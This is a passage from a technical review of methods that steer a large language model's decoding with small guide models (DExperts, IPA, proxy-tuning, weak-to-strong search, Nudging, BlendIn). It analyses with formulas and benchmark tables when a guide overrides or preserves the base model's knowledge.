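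The results for the expert alone help show whether a guide replaces its base model. On its own, the non-toxic expert produced a toxic continuation for 46.4 percent of prompts, not far below plain GPT-2's rate. DExperts' much lower rate must therefore come from the contrast between the two small models. On sentiment, the positive expert alone was better than DExperts at giving negative prompts positive continuations, but it tended to steer every text toward films, which DExperts largely avoided.

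Human raters compared DExperts with plain GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and a further-trained GPT-2 on 120 of the toxicity prompts. In every pairing, they more often judged DExperts to be the less toxic of the two, and they rated it about as fluent as plain GPT-2. Its margin over plain GPT-2 was only 10 percentage points, probably because most continuations of harmless prompts are harmless. Tuning the small models on about 650 comments took three minutes and was enough to match GeDi's toxicity score.

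Liu, Sap and colleagues also steered GPT-3 Ada, which they could access only through OpenAI's API. The API returned probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens, so they reweighted only those. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 51.5 to 11.1 percent.

A small demonstration at the end of the work gave a less reassuring result. It used sentiment guides to steer BART, a model that reads a sentence and reproduces it, toward positivity. "Great food but horrible staff and very very rude workers!" became "A very nice restaurant", which is fluent and positive but omits the complaint. The guides saw only the new text, not the sentence whose meaning BART was supposed to preserve, and nothing in their training rewarded preserving it.

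### A guide trained inside the combination

Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, dropped the anti-expert and multiplied the base model's probabilities by those of a single small model, the adapter:

p̃(token | prefix) ∝ p(token | prefix) · p_adapter(token | prefix)

An ordinary small language model used this way would add all its own tendencies to the output, because nothing cancels them. Lu and colleagues therefore train the adapter while it is combined with the large model. The combined model writes texts, a reward function scores them, and reinforcement learning updates only the adapter, which learns the corrections that raise the combined model's score. The adapter can still have a large influence, even though its factor never exceeds 1. An adapter with no preference gives each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens a probability of about 0.00002, so one that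 strongly favors a token can make its factor some 50,000 times larger.

Training the adapter with GPT-3 itself would have cost too much, so Lu and colleagues used a smaller model. An adapter trained with GPT-2 and then attached to GPT-3 (here text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model) reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 19.7 to 5.6 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for DExperts. When the smaller model had been trained to imitate GPT-3, the share fell to 2.8 percent. The comparison is tilted towards IPA, because Perspective API supplied both the reward used in training and the toxicity scores used in the evaluation.

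The fluency comparison is also doubtful. Lu and colleagues list a perplexity of 11.3 for plain GPT-2 Large, less than half the 25.5 reported in the DExperts paper, yet their figures for PPLM, GeDi and DExperts are identical to that paper's. The two sets of numbers probably come from different measurements, so IPA's score of 11.9 against DExperts' 32.4 is weak evidence of which method produces more fluent text.

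Another task was to write a sentence containing given words in a given order, a requirement that can be checked. GPT-3 succeeded 37.0 percent of the time, GPT-3 with an adapter 88.5 percent and GPT-4 84.8 percent. Raters scored the quality of the adapted sentences at 2.90 out of 3, against 2.84 for GPT-3 alone. The adapter made GPT-3 much better at the task without visibly damaging the writing, although there is little opportunity for damage in a single sentence.

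### Proxy-tuning: a tuned copy and an untuned one

*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the DExperts formula to a broader aim than controlling a single attribute. The anti-expert is a small untuned language model, and the expert is the same model after tuning, for instance to follow instructions. The difference between their logits is the effect of tuning on the small model. The method, called proxy-tuning, adds this difference to the logits of a larger untuned model, normally with α = 1. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) uses the same formula to separate the effects of model size from those of tuning.

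The main experiment used Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. The 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version steered untuned models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. These are the results for the largest:

| Test | 7B chat model alone | 70B untuned | 70B steered | 70B directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, open-ended instructions (% wins) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic (% correct) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
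| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended (% true and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu, Han and colleagues calculate that, averaged over the five tests, proxy-tuning closed 88.1 percent of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 70-billion model, and 91.1 percent for the 13-billion model. These figures make the method look better than it is, because an untuned model often fails to address the question, so almost any model that follows instructions closes most of the gap. By the same calculation, the 7-billion chat model alone would close about 76 percent of the gap for the 70-billion model and 87 percent for the 13-billion model.

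A stricter comparison is between the combination and the guide alone. If the guide had replaced the base model, the combination would have scored about the same as the guide. It scored higher on four of the five tests, and on the fifth, toxicity, both were already at zero. The 70-billion-parameter model must have contributed something that the 7-billion-parameter chat model lacked. On arithmetic, however, the large model scored 9 points above the guide when steered and 28.8 points above it when tuned directly, so steering captured less than a third of the advantage of size.

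Tuning the small model on one task at a time gave better results. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter expert answered 55.8 percent correctly, the steered 70-billion model 62.7 percent, and the directly tuned 70-billion model 63.1 percent. Steering therefore kept nearly all of the large model's advantage over the expert. But with a 13-billion base model, steering reached only 55.9 percent, about the same as the expert alone, while direct tuning reached 59.5 percent.

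On programming, the combination usually did worse than the guide. The expert was a 7-billion model that Meta had trained further on code. On two programming tests it scored 68.9 and 53.6 percent by itself, counting a problem as solved if at least one of ten attempts worked. The steered 13-billion model scored 65.7 and 42.8, and the steered 70-billion model 70.7 and 50.6. Direct tuning of the 70-billion model gave 89.2 and 67.6. Rearranging the formula helps explain this:

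z + (z⁺ − z⁻) = z⁺ + (z − z⁻)

Both sides are the same calculation, which gives the large model and the small tuned model equal weight. The left side describes it as a large model steered by the effect of tuning, and the right side as a small tuned model corrected by the effect of size. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that a larger untuned model's extra general knowledge does not help much once the small model has specialised in code.

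Steering changed the 13-billion-parameter model's most likely next token at 13.5 percent of positions on arithmetic and 17.3 percent on open-ended instructions, most often near the start of the answer. The top token usually stayed the same, but this does not prove that the base model determined the content. Many tokens are obvious from the preceding ones, and a change in the first few words can shape the rest of the answer. Steering only those first words worked poorly, because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly. Nudging, a later method, uses tokens from a small tuned model wherever the base model is uncertain.

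Unlike DExperts, proxy-tuning does not first exclude tokens to which the large model gives low probability. Liu, Han and colleagues tuned the small model on arithmetic solutions that state the answer after four hash signs. More than 99.7 percent of the steered large models' answers then used this marker, which the large models would hardly ever have produced on their own. The unlimited ratio between the tuned and untuned small models' probabilities was useful here because it transferred a format. It could promote a wrong answer just as easily if the tuned model gave that answer a much higher probability than the untuned one did.

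### Does steering preserve more knowledge than tuning?

On open-ended TruthfulQA, the steered 70-billion-parameter model was more truthful than the directly tuned one. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as who really caused the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trained classifiers judged 92.3 percent of the steered model's answers truthful, compared with 85.8 percent for the directly tuned model. The steered model was slightly less informative, at 92.8 percent compared with 93.8 percent. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that guidance during decoding may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages, because it does not change the large model's weights.

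Direct tuning can do such damage. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found that training a model to give answers beyond its own knowledge encourages it to make up facts. Restricting the training answers to what the model could recall reduced this in two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that limiting how far tuning shifts a model's output distribution reduces the loss of facts without making the model worse at following instructions. Both remedies are better ways of tuning, so changing the weights does not have to cause this damage. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) even finds that models trained to reason retrieve structured knowledge better than their untuned versions.

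Steering can have this problem too. If tuning trains the small model to generate claims about facts it hasn't learned, that tendency is part of the difference z⁺ − z⁻, and the formula passes it on to the large model.

Other results from the same experiments fit the knowledge explanation badly, because a model that had kept more of its knowledge should have done better on those tests too. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the model only has to recognise the right answer, direct tuning scored 68.3 percent and steering 59.2 percent. On TriviaQA, which asks for plain facts, direct tuning was slightly ahead with the 70-billion-parameter model and clearly ahead with the 13-billion-parameter one.

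A change of style is a more likely cause. The words that steering promoted most on TruthfulQA came from phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". An answer can score well on TruthfulQA by challenging the question's false premise, and a cautious answer can do that without much knowledge. Raising α from 0.2 to 2 made the answers steadily more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because the model declined to answer more often at higher values. Refusals alone cannot explain the result at α = 1, since the steered model also led on answers that were both true and informative. But the large model could give more careful answers without having retained more facts.

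*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* reports that combining an untuned large model with a small tuned one achieved most of the factual improvement gained by tuning the large model itself. This suggests that steering can leave much of a large model's knowledge usable, but it does not show that steering preserves more knowledge than direct tuning does.

### Letting the large model write the drafts

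The ratio between a tuned and an untuned model can also score whole passages. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, use it to choose among drafts written by the large model. Suppose that tuning has made the small model p⁺ the best possible compromise between a reward r and staying close to the untuned model p⁻. Rearranging the earlier formula for that compromise gives

r(x) = β · log [p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)] + a constant

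where the constant depends only on the prompt. The logarithm of the ratio therefore ranks finished replies exactly as the reward would. The program can add up the logarithms token by token, and the running total estimates how promising an unfinished reply is. The estimate assumes that the small tuned model will finish the reply, so it is only approximate when a larger model does.

For the 70-billion models, the search works as follows:

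1. The large model extends each of the two current drafts in two different ways, by 30 tokens each time.
2. The two small models score all four results by log p⁺ − log p⁻.
3. The program keeps the two best and repeats the process until the replies are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

As in Mudgal and colleagues' blockwise control, the large model writes every word, which limits the guide's influence. If a program picks one of four drafts, no passage can become more than four times as likely as before, however highly the guide scores it. The limit applies to each choice separately, so after ten choices the full text could be up to about a million times as likely, but the large model still produced each passage by ordinary sampling.

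Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested the search on 805 instructions from AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. The Zephyr guide, a tuned 7-billion-parameter model, won only 13.2 percent of its comparisons when it answered alone. The table compares the search with applying the same difference token by token, as proxy-tuning does, and with choosing the best of four complete replies. All figures are length-adjusted win rates, in percent.

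| Large model | Alone | Token by token | Best of four | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | not possible | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0 | not possible | 19.6 | 20.1 |

Another guide, Tulu, had a win rate of 9.5 percent by itself but raised Llama 3 70B's to 39.1 percent. A model that writes worse replies can evidently still be used to pick out better ones, at least when it is compared with an untuned copy. The token-by-token method slightly lowered Llama 2's score with Zephyr and raised it by only 0.4 points with Tulu. When a large model already follows instructions well, adding a weak model's preferences to every token seems to bring its writing closer to the weak model's level.

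The gain for GPT-3.5 came almost entirely from having four replies to choose from, since searching during writing added only half a point. These win rates measure how often GPT-4 Turbo picked a reply, and the reply it picked may not be correct. Zhou, Liu and colleagues leave open whether the search helps on tasks with a right answer.

With a tuned and an untuned 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as guides, the search clearly beat token-level steering on summaries, where it nearly matched direct tuning of the large models. On film-review sentiment, token-level steering worked better when the models shared a vocabulary and the experimenters had chosen a suitable steering strength. One possible reason is that changing a single word, such as "hate" to "love", can reverse the sentiment, while a better summary may need a different sentence.

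### Vocabulary, access and cost

Adding logits requires all the models to have the same vocabulary, because otherwise their logits don't correspond to the same tokens. This ruled out the token-by-token method for Llama 3 in the table above, since the guides used Llama 2's vocabulary. The search avoids the problem by converting each draft to ordinary text, which the small models split into their own tokens.

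In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove the shared-vocabulary restriction for proxy-tuning itself. A byte is the basic unit in which computers store text, usually one letter in English. Their program ByteSampler finds the probability of each possible next byte by adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that fit the text so far and continue with that byte. Models with different vocabularies then predict over the same 256 possible bytes, so the usual formula applies.

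The new method allowed a test on a later pair of model families, in which the difference between the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, and its instruction-tuned version steered the untuned Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K arithmetic, the tuned OLMo 2 scored 51.9 percent, Llama alone 55.3 percent and the steered Llama 76.6 percent. On the MMLU exam, they scored 35.2, 27.8 and 59.5 percent, respectively.

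These results are stronger evidence against replacement than those of the Llama 2 experiments. Random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions gives 25 percent, so the untuned model seemed to have almost no relevant knowledge when it had to reason to an answer without examples. The combination scored 24 points higher than the guide, so the guide cannot have supplied the knowledge behind that gain. More likely, the guide supplied a way of working through the questions and Llama supplied the facts. However, Hayase and colleagues did not include a directly tuned Llama, so the test cannot show how much of the larger model's ability was still lost.

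Working with bytes slows generation because an English token covers about four and a half characters, so the program makes several choices where a normal model makes one. Even with a shared vocabulary, every model must process every token. On a single graphics card, DExperts took between 2 and 3.6 times as long as GPT-2 Large alone, depending on the guides' size. Proxy-tuning slowed Llama 2 by a factor of about 2.4 at 13 billion parameters and 1.5 at 70 billion. Running the models in parallel removes most of the delay but needs more hardware. Weak-to-strong search needs several drafts from the large model, which usually uses more compute than any other part of the system.

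Access to the probabilities can be a greater obstacle than cost. In the GPT-3.5 experiment by Liu, Han and colleagues, OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partly written reply, so they could steer only which letter the model chose in multiple-choice questions about recent news. The 7-billion-parameter expert, tuned on relevant articles, answered 37.2 percent correctly. Steering GPT-3.5 with the difference between this expert and its untuned copy raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2 to 56.5 percent. Lu and colleagues could not attach their adapter to GPT-4 in 2023 because they had no access to its logits.

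## When does a small guide replace the large model instead of guiding it?

When a small code model steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the combination did about as well as the small model alone, and much of the large model's potential went unused. In the extreme case, called overshadowing, the small model rather than the large one determines the content of the output, which then lacks knowledge or skill that the large model has.

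Some losses come from the attribute itself. A rhyming line has less room for facts than free prose, whatever method produces the rhyme. Steered text should therefore be compared with the base model's own texts that have the attribute, the distribution p(x|a), rather than with its ordinary output. For a common attribute such as cheerfulness, an experimenter can generate many unsteered replies and keep the cheerful ones. If 90 percent of those give the right boiling point and only 50 percent of the steered replies do, the steering caused the difference. Yang and Klein apply a similar standard to FUDGE. They want the base model's distribution "left otherwise intact", because a formal translation from Spanish is pointless if it loses the original meaning.

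### Three claims in one critique

The critique that a strong guide replaces the large model combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: the guide determines which token comes next, the guide's training domain shows in the text, and the output lacks knowledge or reasoning that the base model has.

*Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) reviews earlier methods and concludes that small models can "meaningfully influence stronger generators". Nudging, which inserts a tuned model's tokens where the base model is uncertain, shows that a small guide can determine some tokens without reducing the large model's ability. With tokens from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the untuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 46.2 percent on GSM8K arithmetic. The small chat model scored 25.5 percent by itself and the large chat model 48.5 percent. In a forum post titled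 *RL capability gains might mostly come from better self-elicitation*, the user faul_sname observes that the inserted tokens were mostly transitional phrases, not the substance of the problems.

Nudging closed nine tenths of the gap between the small chat model and the large one. Proxy-tuning, which adjusts the probabilities at every token, closed less than a third of it with the same models and test, though the two experiments may have used different prompts. Replacing a few tokens can apparently do less harm than adjusting all of them.

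A guide's training domain can also show in the output without any loss of knowledge. Proxy-tuned models marked their arithmetic answers with four hash signs because the small model's training data did, but this doesn't affect whether the answers are right. Text can also degrade when the guide has no training domain. Steering with a PPLM word list at a high step size reduced a text about potatoes to one repeated word.

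Most published versions of the critique make only one of these claims. *Air-Decoding* comes closest to a general statement, arguing that when the steering is strong, the output will "excessively favor the attribute distribution" and neglect basic meaning and grammar. Its evidence covers fluency but not facts or reasoning.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, make a claim about expertise. They consider a base model specialised in a field such as mathematics, steered by a general model with better safety training, and argue that the guide's habits override what the specialist has learned. They call a position in the text "domain-hard" if choosing the right token there takes specialist knowledge. Formally, if w\* is the base model's most likely token, the position is domain-hard when

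P_guide(w\* | prefix) ≪ P_base(w\* | prefix)

This formula detects when the guide disagrees with the base model, but not whether the guide disagrees out of ignorance. If the base model is about to write something harmful and the guide gives that token a low probability, the position also fits the formula, even though the user wants the guide to override the base model there. Establishing overshadowing also requires showing that the base model's token was the better one.

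The main example shows that the three claims don't always hold together. When Qwen3-8B guided Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.0 to 27.7 percent, but 84.8 percent of the wrong outputs contained the right answer. The guide had lowered the probability of the token that ends a reply, so Mathstral kept writing after it had solved the problem, and the grading program took a later number as the answer. The guide had changed a decisive token and sharply lowered the score, but it left most of the reasoning intact.

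### When one token overtakes another

A guide with steering strength ω multiplies each token's probability p by its attribute score s raised to the power ω. Token i therefore becomes more likely than token j when pᵢ · sᵢ^ω > pⱼ · sⱼ^ω. Taking logarithms gives the override condition:

ω · log(sᵢ/sⱼ) > log(pⱼ/pᵢ)

The left side measures how strongly the guide favors token i over token j, and the right side measures how strongly the base model favors j over i. The guide's size doesn't appear in the condition, so a classifier with 1,000 parameters can override a model with 70 billion if its scores for the two tokens differ enough or ω is high enough. A higher ω also amplifies the guide's mistakes. If the guide overrates one token relative to another by a factor of 2, that error becomes a factor of 32 at ω = 5.

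In the boiling-point example, the base model assigns "100" 45 times the probability of "wonderfully", but the attribute score of "wonderfully" is 2.375 times that of "100". The natural logarithms of these ratios are 3.81 and 0.865, so "wonderfully" becomes more likely than "100" when ω exceeds 3.81/0.865, or about 4.4.

The chosen token becomes part of the prefix, so it affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Suppose the program switches the guide off after this one token. Suppose also that the base model then gives the right temperature every time after "100", 60 percent of the time after "a" and 10 percent of the time after "wonderfully", where it tends to write about tea instead.

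| ω | "100" | "a" | "wonderfully" | Replies with the right temperature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 95 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 92 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 77 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 11 |

The base model's weights are the same in every row, and the guide adds no information about water. The base model still contains that knowledge but seldom uses it once a reply has gone in this direction.

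With random sampling, accuracy declines gradually as ω increases, starting well below ω = 4.4. With greedy decoding, the reply stays the same until ω reaches 4.4 and then changes completely. A real text has many points where the output can change like this, each with its own threshold, and an increase in ω can cross many of these thresholds at once. This may be why *Air-Decoding* describes a critical strength above which fluency drops rapidly.

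One mistake by an unreliable guide can also make the next more likely. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) gives an arithmetic example in which Nudging inserts a plus sign where the solution needs a minus. The wrong sign leaves the base model less certain about the next steps, which triggers more insertions. The unreliable guide supplies 28 percent of the tokens and the answer is wrong, while a reliable guide supplies 12 percent and the answer is right.

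Tests with nine models and six benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Combinations in which the guide supplied more than about a fifth of the tokens generally did worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the benchmarks. Hard questions could produce the same correlation, because they make the base model uncertain and are also more likely to end in a wrong answer. Limiting insertions to 15 percent of tokens made the difficult combinations even worse, which suggests that performance depends on the quality of the inserted tokens. However, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* reports that the best share of tokens to steer is often smaller with small value functions than with larger ones.

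Gan and colleagues propose a gentler method, BlendIn, which averages the two models' probabilities wherever the base model's top probability is below 0.4:

p_blend = α · p_guide + (1 − α) · p_base

The weight α is the guide's top probability divided by the sum of both models' top probabilities, plus a small bonus if the guide's token is also plausible under the base model. The program then takes the most likely token in the blend. Gan and colleagues contrast this with "replacing or overriding" the base model.

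Blending the two models' predictions can be closer to replacement than it sounds. Suppose the models have different top tokens, and each gives the other's top token almost no probability. If the top probabilities are g for the guide and b for the base model, the guide's token ends up with about g²/(g + b) and the base model's with about b²/(g + b). The more confident model's token therefore becomes the more likely one, and a small model can be confidently wrong. Blending helps most when the models partly agree, because a token to which both give a fairly high probability can then outrank either model's top token.

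### What exact steering guarantees

If the attribute score is correct for every prefix and ω = 1, the steered texts follow p(x|a), the base model's own conditional distribution. The best defence against the critique is that the guide then determines only which texts count as having the attribute, and cannot replace the base model's knowledge with its own.

The change to the distribution also has a limit. From Bayes' rule, p(x|a)/p(x) = p(a|x)/p(a), so the KL divergence is

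KL(p(x|a) ‖ p(x)) = Σ p(x|a) · log [p(a|x) / p(a)] ≤ −log p(a)

The inequality holds because p(a|x) is at most 1. If one in ten of the base model's texts has the attribute, the limit is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

This limit applies to the whole text, regardless of length. The divergence of a text is the sum of the average divergences at its tokens, so a 100-token reply averages at most 0.033 bits per token. The human text in the nucleus-sampling experiments had a perplexity of 12.38, or about 3.6 bits per token and 363 bits per 100 tokens. By this rough measure, the attribute accounts for less than one percent of the information needed to specify the text. The steering can be uneven, though, and a single important token may use most of the 3.3 bits.

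Bayes' rule also limits the effect on any particular kind of text:

p(x|a) ≤ p(x) / p(a)

When p(a) = 0.1, steering can make any kind of reply at most ten times as likely as it was under the base model. So if the base model gives a wrong boiling point in 1 percent of its replies, the steered model gives one in at most 10 percent.

But if the base model is wrong 10 percent of the time, the limit rises to 100 percent, because all the cheerful replies might be wrong ones. Perfect steering would then produce only wrong answers. A real model is unlikely to be that extreme, but a weaker link between cheerfulness and error is plausible. If people who write cheerfully about a subject are also less careful with facts, a model trained on their writing will probably have the same tendency. Steering toward cheerfulness would then lower accuracy even with a perfect guide. This would not be overshadowing,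 because the mistakes are the base model's own.

A guide that stays within the same limit can choose among the things the base model already does, but it can hardly make the model much more capable. A quantilizer, a proposed kind of AI system, picks at random from the best fraction of options in a base distribution. Picking from the best tenth moves the distribution by 3.3 bits, the same as conditioning on an attribute that one text in ten clearly has. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this adds so little optimisation that using a larger model with more training would probably help more.

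### How the guarantee fails

An exponent ω above 1 can move the reply further than exact steering could. In the boiling-point example, the attribute has a probability of 0.419 at the start of the reply, so exact steering can move the whole reply by at most 1.3 bits. The choice of the first token accounts for 0.02 bits at ω = 1 and 2.3 bits at ω = 5. The second figure already exceeds the limit for the whole reply, and the guide can still influence every later token.

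A higher exponent would have a clear meaning if it were applied to finished texts. If p(a|x) is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would call a text positive, its fifth power is the chance that five independently chosen raters would all call it positive. That is a rarer attribute, with a higher limit on the divergence. An exponent applied token by token doesn't have this meaning.

A moderate exponent can still be worth using if the guide's scores are underconfident, as GeDi's are after length normalisation. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) steers a large image model by the difference between a small model before and after training on a reward, much as proxy-tuning does for text. As the strength of steering increased, every measure of quality rose to a broad peak and then fell. Even the small model's training reward fell beyond the peak. At the peak, the steered model matched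 or beat the small trained model on most measures and kept the large model's abilities.

**Errors outside the training domain.** The guarantee holds only if the guide correctly scores the texts that the base model writes, which may be quite unlike the texts the guide was trained on. A classifier trained on film reviews might have seen bare numbers mainly in complaints, such as "2 out of 10". If it gives "100" a score of 0.02 instead of 0.40, the probability of "100" falls from 0.86 to 0.23, even at ω = 1. "A" becomes the most likely token, although it is no better a way to start the answer than before. A low strength therefore gives little protection against a large error.

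A guide can replace the large model even if it is highly accurate on its own test set. A classifier trained on reviews can rank reviews well but score words that rarely occur in them almost arbitrarily, and those words may be the large model's main alternatives at an important step.

A guide of GeDi's type scores the text so far, not how it might continue. *Air-Decoding* gives an example in which such a guide steers a continuation of "The painting" toward positivity. The guide gives "good" a probability of 0.1 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one, for a score of 0.909. "Of" has probabilities of 0.03 and 0.05 and scores only 0.375, even though "The painting good" is barely English. "The painting of" could begin an enthusiastic text as easily as a hostile one, so a score that accounted for possible continuations would be close to neutral.

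Suppose the base model assigns "of" 100 times the probability of "good". By the override condition, "good" overtakes "of" at ω = 5.2. *Air-Decoding* proposes first compressing the guide's probabilities by replacing each probability p with −1/ln p. This keeps tokens in the same order under each label but brings their values closer together. The scores become 0.667 for "good" and 0.46 for "of", and the threshold rises to 12.4. For these two words, the change has the same effect as dividing ω by 2.4. It gives the base model's grammar more weight but doesn't give the guide any information about what could follow "of".

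In the sentiment test with GPT-2 Medium, *Air-Decoding* reports that 96.8 percent of its own method's texts had the right sentiment, with a perplexity of 26.7. GeDi reached 94.2 percent with a perplexity of 169.9. Strong control evidently does not have to distort the text as much as GeDi does.

The guarantee still holds for a rare attribute but offers little protection. If one text in a million has the attribute, the limit on the divergence is about 20 bits, and a particular kind of text can become up to a million times as likely. An error that the base model makes once in a million texts could then dominate the output. If 90 percent of texts already have the attribute, the limits are 0.15 bits and a factor of 1.11.

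Rare attributes are also harder to score. If a classifier is trained on the base model's own texts, a million samples will contain about one positive example. If it is trained on human-written examples instead, it learns from texts that may differ from anything the base model writes. The base model's own texts with a very rare attribute may also be poor, in which case even exact steering would give poor results.

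Whether the guide takes over depends on how often the attribute occurs after the particular prompt. A positive continuation is common after "The meal was" but much rarer after "The food is awful". The same guide at the same strength may therefore work well on one prompt and ruin the output on another.

### What each kind of guide can put into a text

All these guides can override the base model's preferred token, but they differ in what else they can contribute.

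| Guide | How its training domain can show | Main way to lose the base model's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | The listed words appear too often | Repetition and loss of the subject |
| Classifier or reward model | It prefers words that scored well in its training data | Distorted choices among the base model's words |
| Two labels or two language models compared | Differences unrelated to the attribute affect the scores | The small models' difference outweighs better judgement |
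| One small language model | Its general habits and subject matter enter directly | The small model writes the content |

A sentiment classifier with about 1,000 parameters cannot write text, because it has no vocabulary, grammar or facts of its own to substitute for the base model's. Giving it too much influence distorts the text, but the wrong words still come from the base model. A guide with its own knowledge of language and facts could in principle determine every word, because choosing freely among 200 candidates at each step can supply up to 7.6 bits per token, about twice the 3.6 bits in typical human text.

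The distortion can still produce false statements. If a classifier has learned from travel reviews that "Sydney" is a more positive word than "Canberra", it may push the base model toward the wrong capital of Australia. Sydney was already among the base model's candidates, and the classifier raised its probability because of the word's sentiment, not because of any information about capitals.

Steering through activations carries the same risk, which is why Dathathri and colleagues gave PPLM its safeguards. CREST, which Gan and colleagues propose for specialised models, also steers activations, but only for an initial stretch of the reply. The base model then continues alone, which is a reason to expect CREST to stop on time. Gan and colleagues argue that steering activations leaves the token probabilities unmodified, including that of the token that ends the reply, but this is a weaker reason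 because changed activations lead to changed probabilities.

Larger reward models contain more knowledge, and one built from a language model may well contain facts about capitals. In token-by-token steering, however, that knowledge affects the text only through the score the reward model gives each candidate token. A reward model trained to recognise correct answers could score "Canberra" higher when the question is about Australia's capital, but training on tone does not reward this.

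GeDi's guide, by contrast, is a language model and can write complete texts. When it wrote alone from book openings, it produced film reviews. A guide of this kind could in principle replace the large model, and how much of the output reads like the guide's own text depends on how the program uses the guide's probabilities.

The question about Australia's capital shows the difference. Suppose the large untuned model gives Canberra 0.90 and Sydney 0.10. A small untuned model gives them 0.30 and 0.70, and its tuned version 0.20 and 0.80, so both small models prefer the wrong city. Here are the probabilities of Canberra after steering:

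| Method | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the ratio of tuned to untuned, as in proxy-tuning | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Multiply by the tuned model's probabilities | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The ratio removes most of the small model's gaps in knowledge, because both versions share them. This leaves the effect of tuning, which slightly favoured Sydney in this example. Multiplying by the tuned model's probabilities adds all of its gaps in knowledge, and at a strength of 3 the small model's answer becomes the most likely. Nudging would keep the large model's answer because its probability of 0.90 is well above the threshold below which Nudging inserts a token. But if the large model's probability were spread over many possible answers, Nudging would insert "Sydney", replacing the large model's token with the small model's.

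Lu and colleagues' adapters can learn not to override the large model's correct answers, such as "Canberra", if wrong answers lower the reward. They don't learn this from a reward that measures only toxicity.

Even with the ratio, the small tuned model sometimes determines the output completely. Proxy-tuning with α = 1 samples each token in proportion to p · p⁺/p⁻, where p is the large model, p⁺ the tuned small model and p⁻ the untuned one. At any position where p and p⁻ give the same probabilities, they cancel, and the token is drawn from p⁺ alone. This replaces the large model's choice but loses no knowledge at that step, because the large model's prediction was the same as the small untuned model's. When p and p⁻ differ, the large model's advantage is the ratio p/p⁻, which is lost from the output if the small tuned model's preference for another token outweighs it.

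The small guide need not take over often, even with large models. *LLMdoctor* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter guide to steer models from the Tulu 2 family with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The steered 70-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 82.5 percent against a fixed 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 82.0 percent for the same large model tuned directly on preferences. If the guide had simply taken over, the combination probably could not have kept up with a directly tuned model ten times the guide's size. But these comparisons measure which reply a judge prefers, and a fluent, helpful reply can win even if it contains a factual error.

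## How much of the large model's ability survives guidance in experiments?

Even on arithmetic problems, whose answers a program can check, an untuned model's score depends heavily on the prompt, so the measured benefit of guidance depends on which prompt is used for comparison. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) reports that the untuned Gemma 2 27B solved 6.7 percent of GSM8K arithmetic problems when given only an instruction and the question, and 70.2 percent with three sample exchanges in the prompt. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports 82.6 percent with four worked problems in the prompt. A guide that brought Gemma to 75 percent would therefore score about 68 points above the model with the bare question, but about 8 points below the model with four worked problems.

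### A small model for the uncertain steps

Nudging rests on the premise that alignment, here meaning training a model to follow instructions, mostly changes a few stylistic words. Knowledge and reasoning would then come from earlier training on large amounts of text, and a small tuned model could supply the style. To test this, Fei and colleagues had tuned models write answers and checked how the untuned version of each model ranked every token. They called a position alignment-related if the token was not among the untuned model's top three. With Llama 2 70B on arithmetic, the untuned model gave its top token a probability below 0.5 at only 11 percent of positions, but these included more than 80 percent of the alignment-related ones.

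Small and large tuned models also tended to agree at alignment-related positions. In the Llama 2 family, the large model's token was among the small model's top three at 82.6 percent of these positions in arithmetic and 65.4 percent in the MMLU exam. Agreement was much weaker in OLMo, a family of open models, at 38.0 percent in arithmetic and 42.7 percent in MMLU.

Nudging works as follows:

1. The untuned base model writes by greedy decoding as long as its top token has a probability of at least 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model family.
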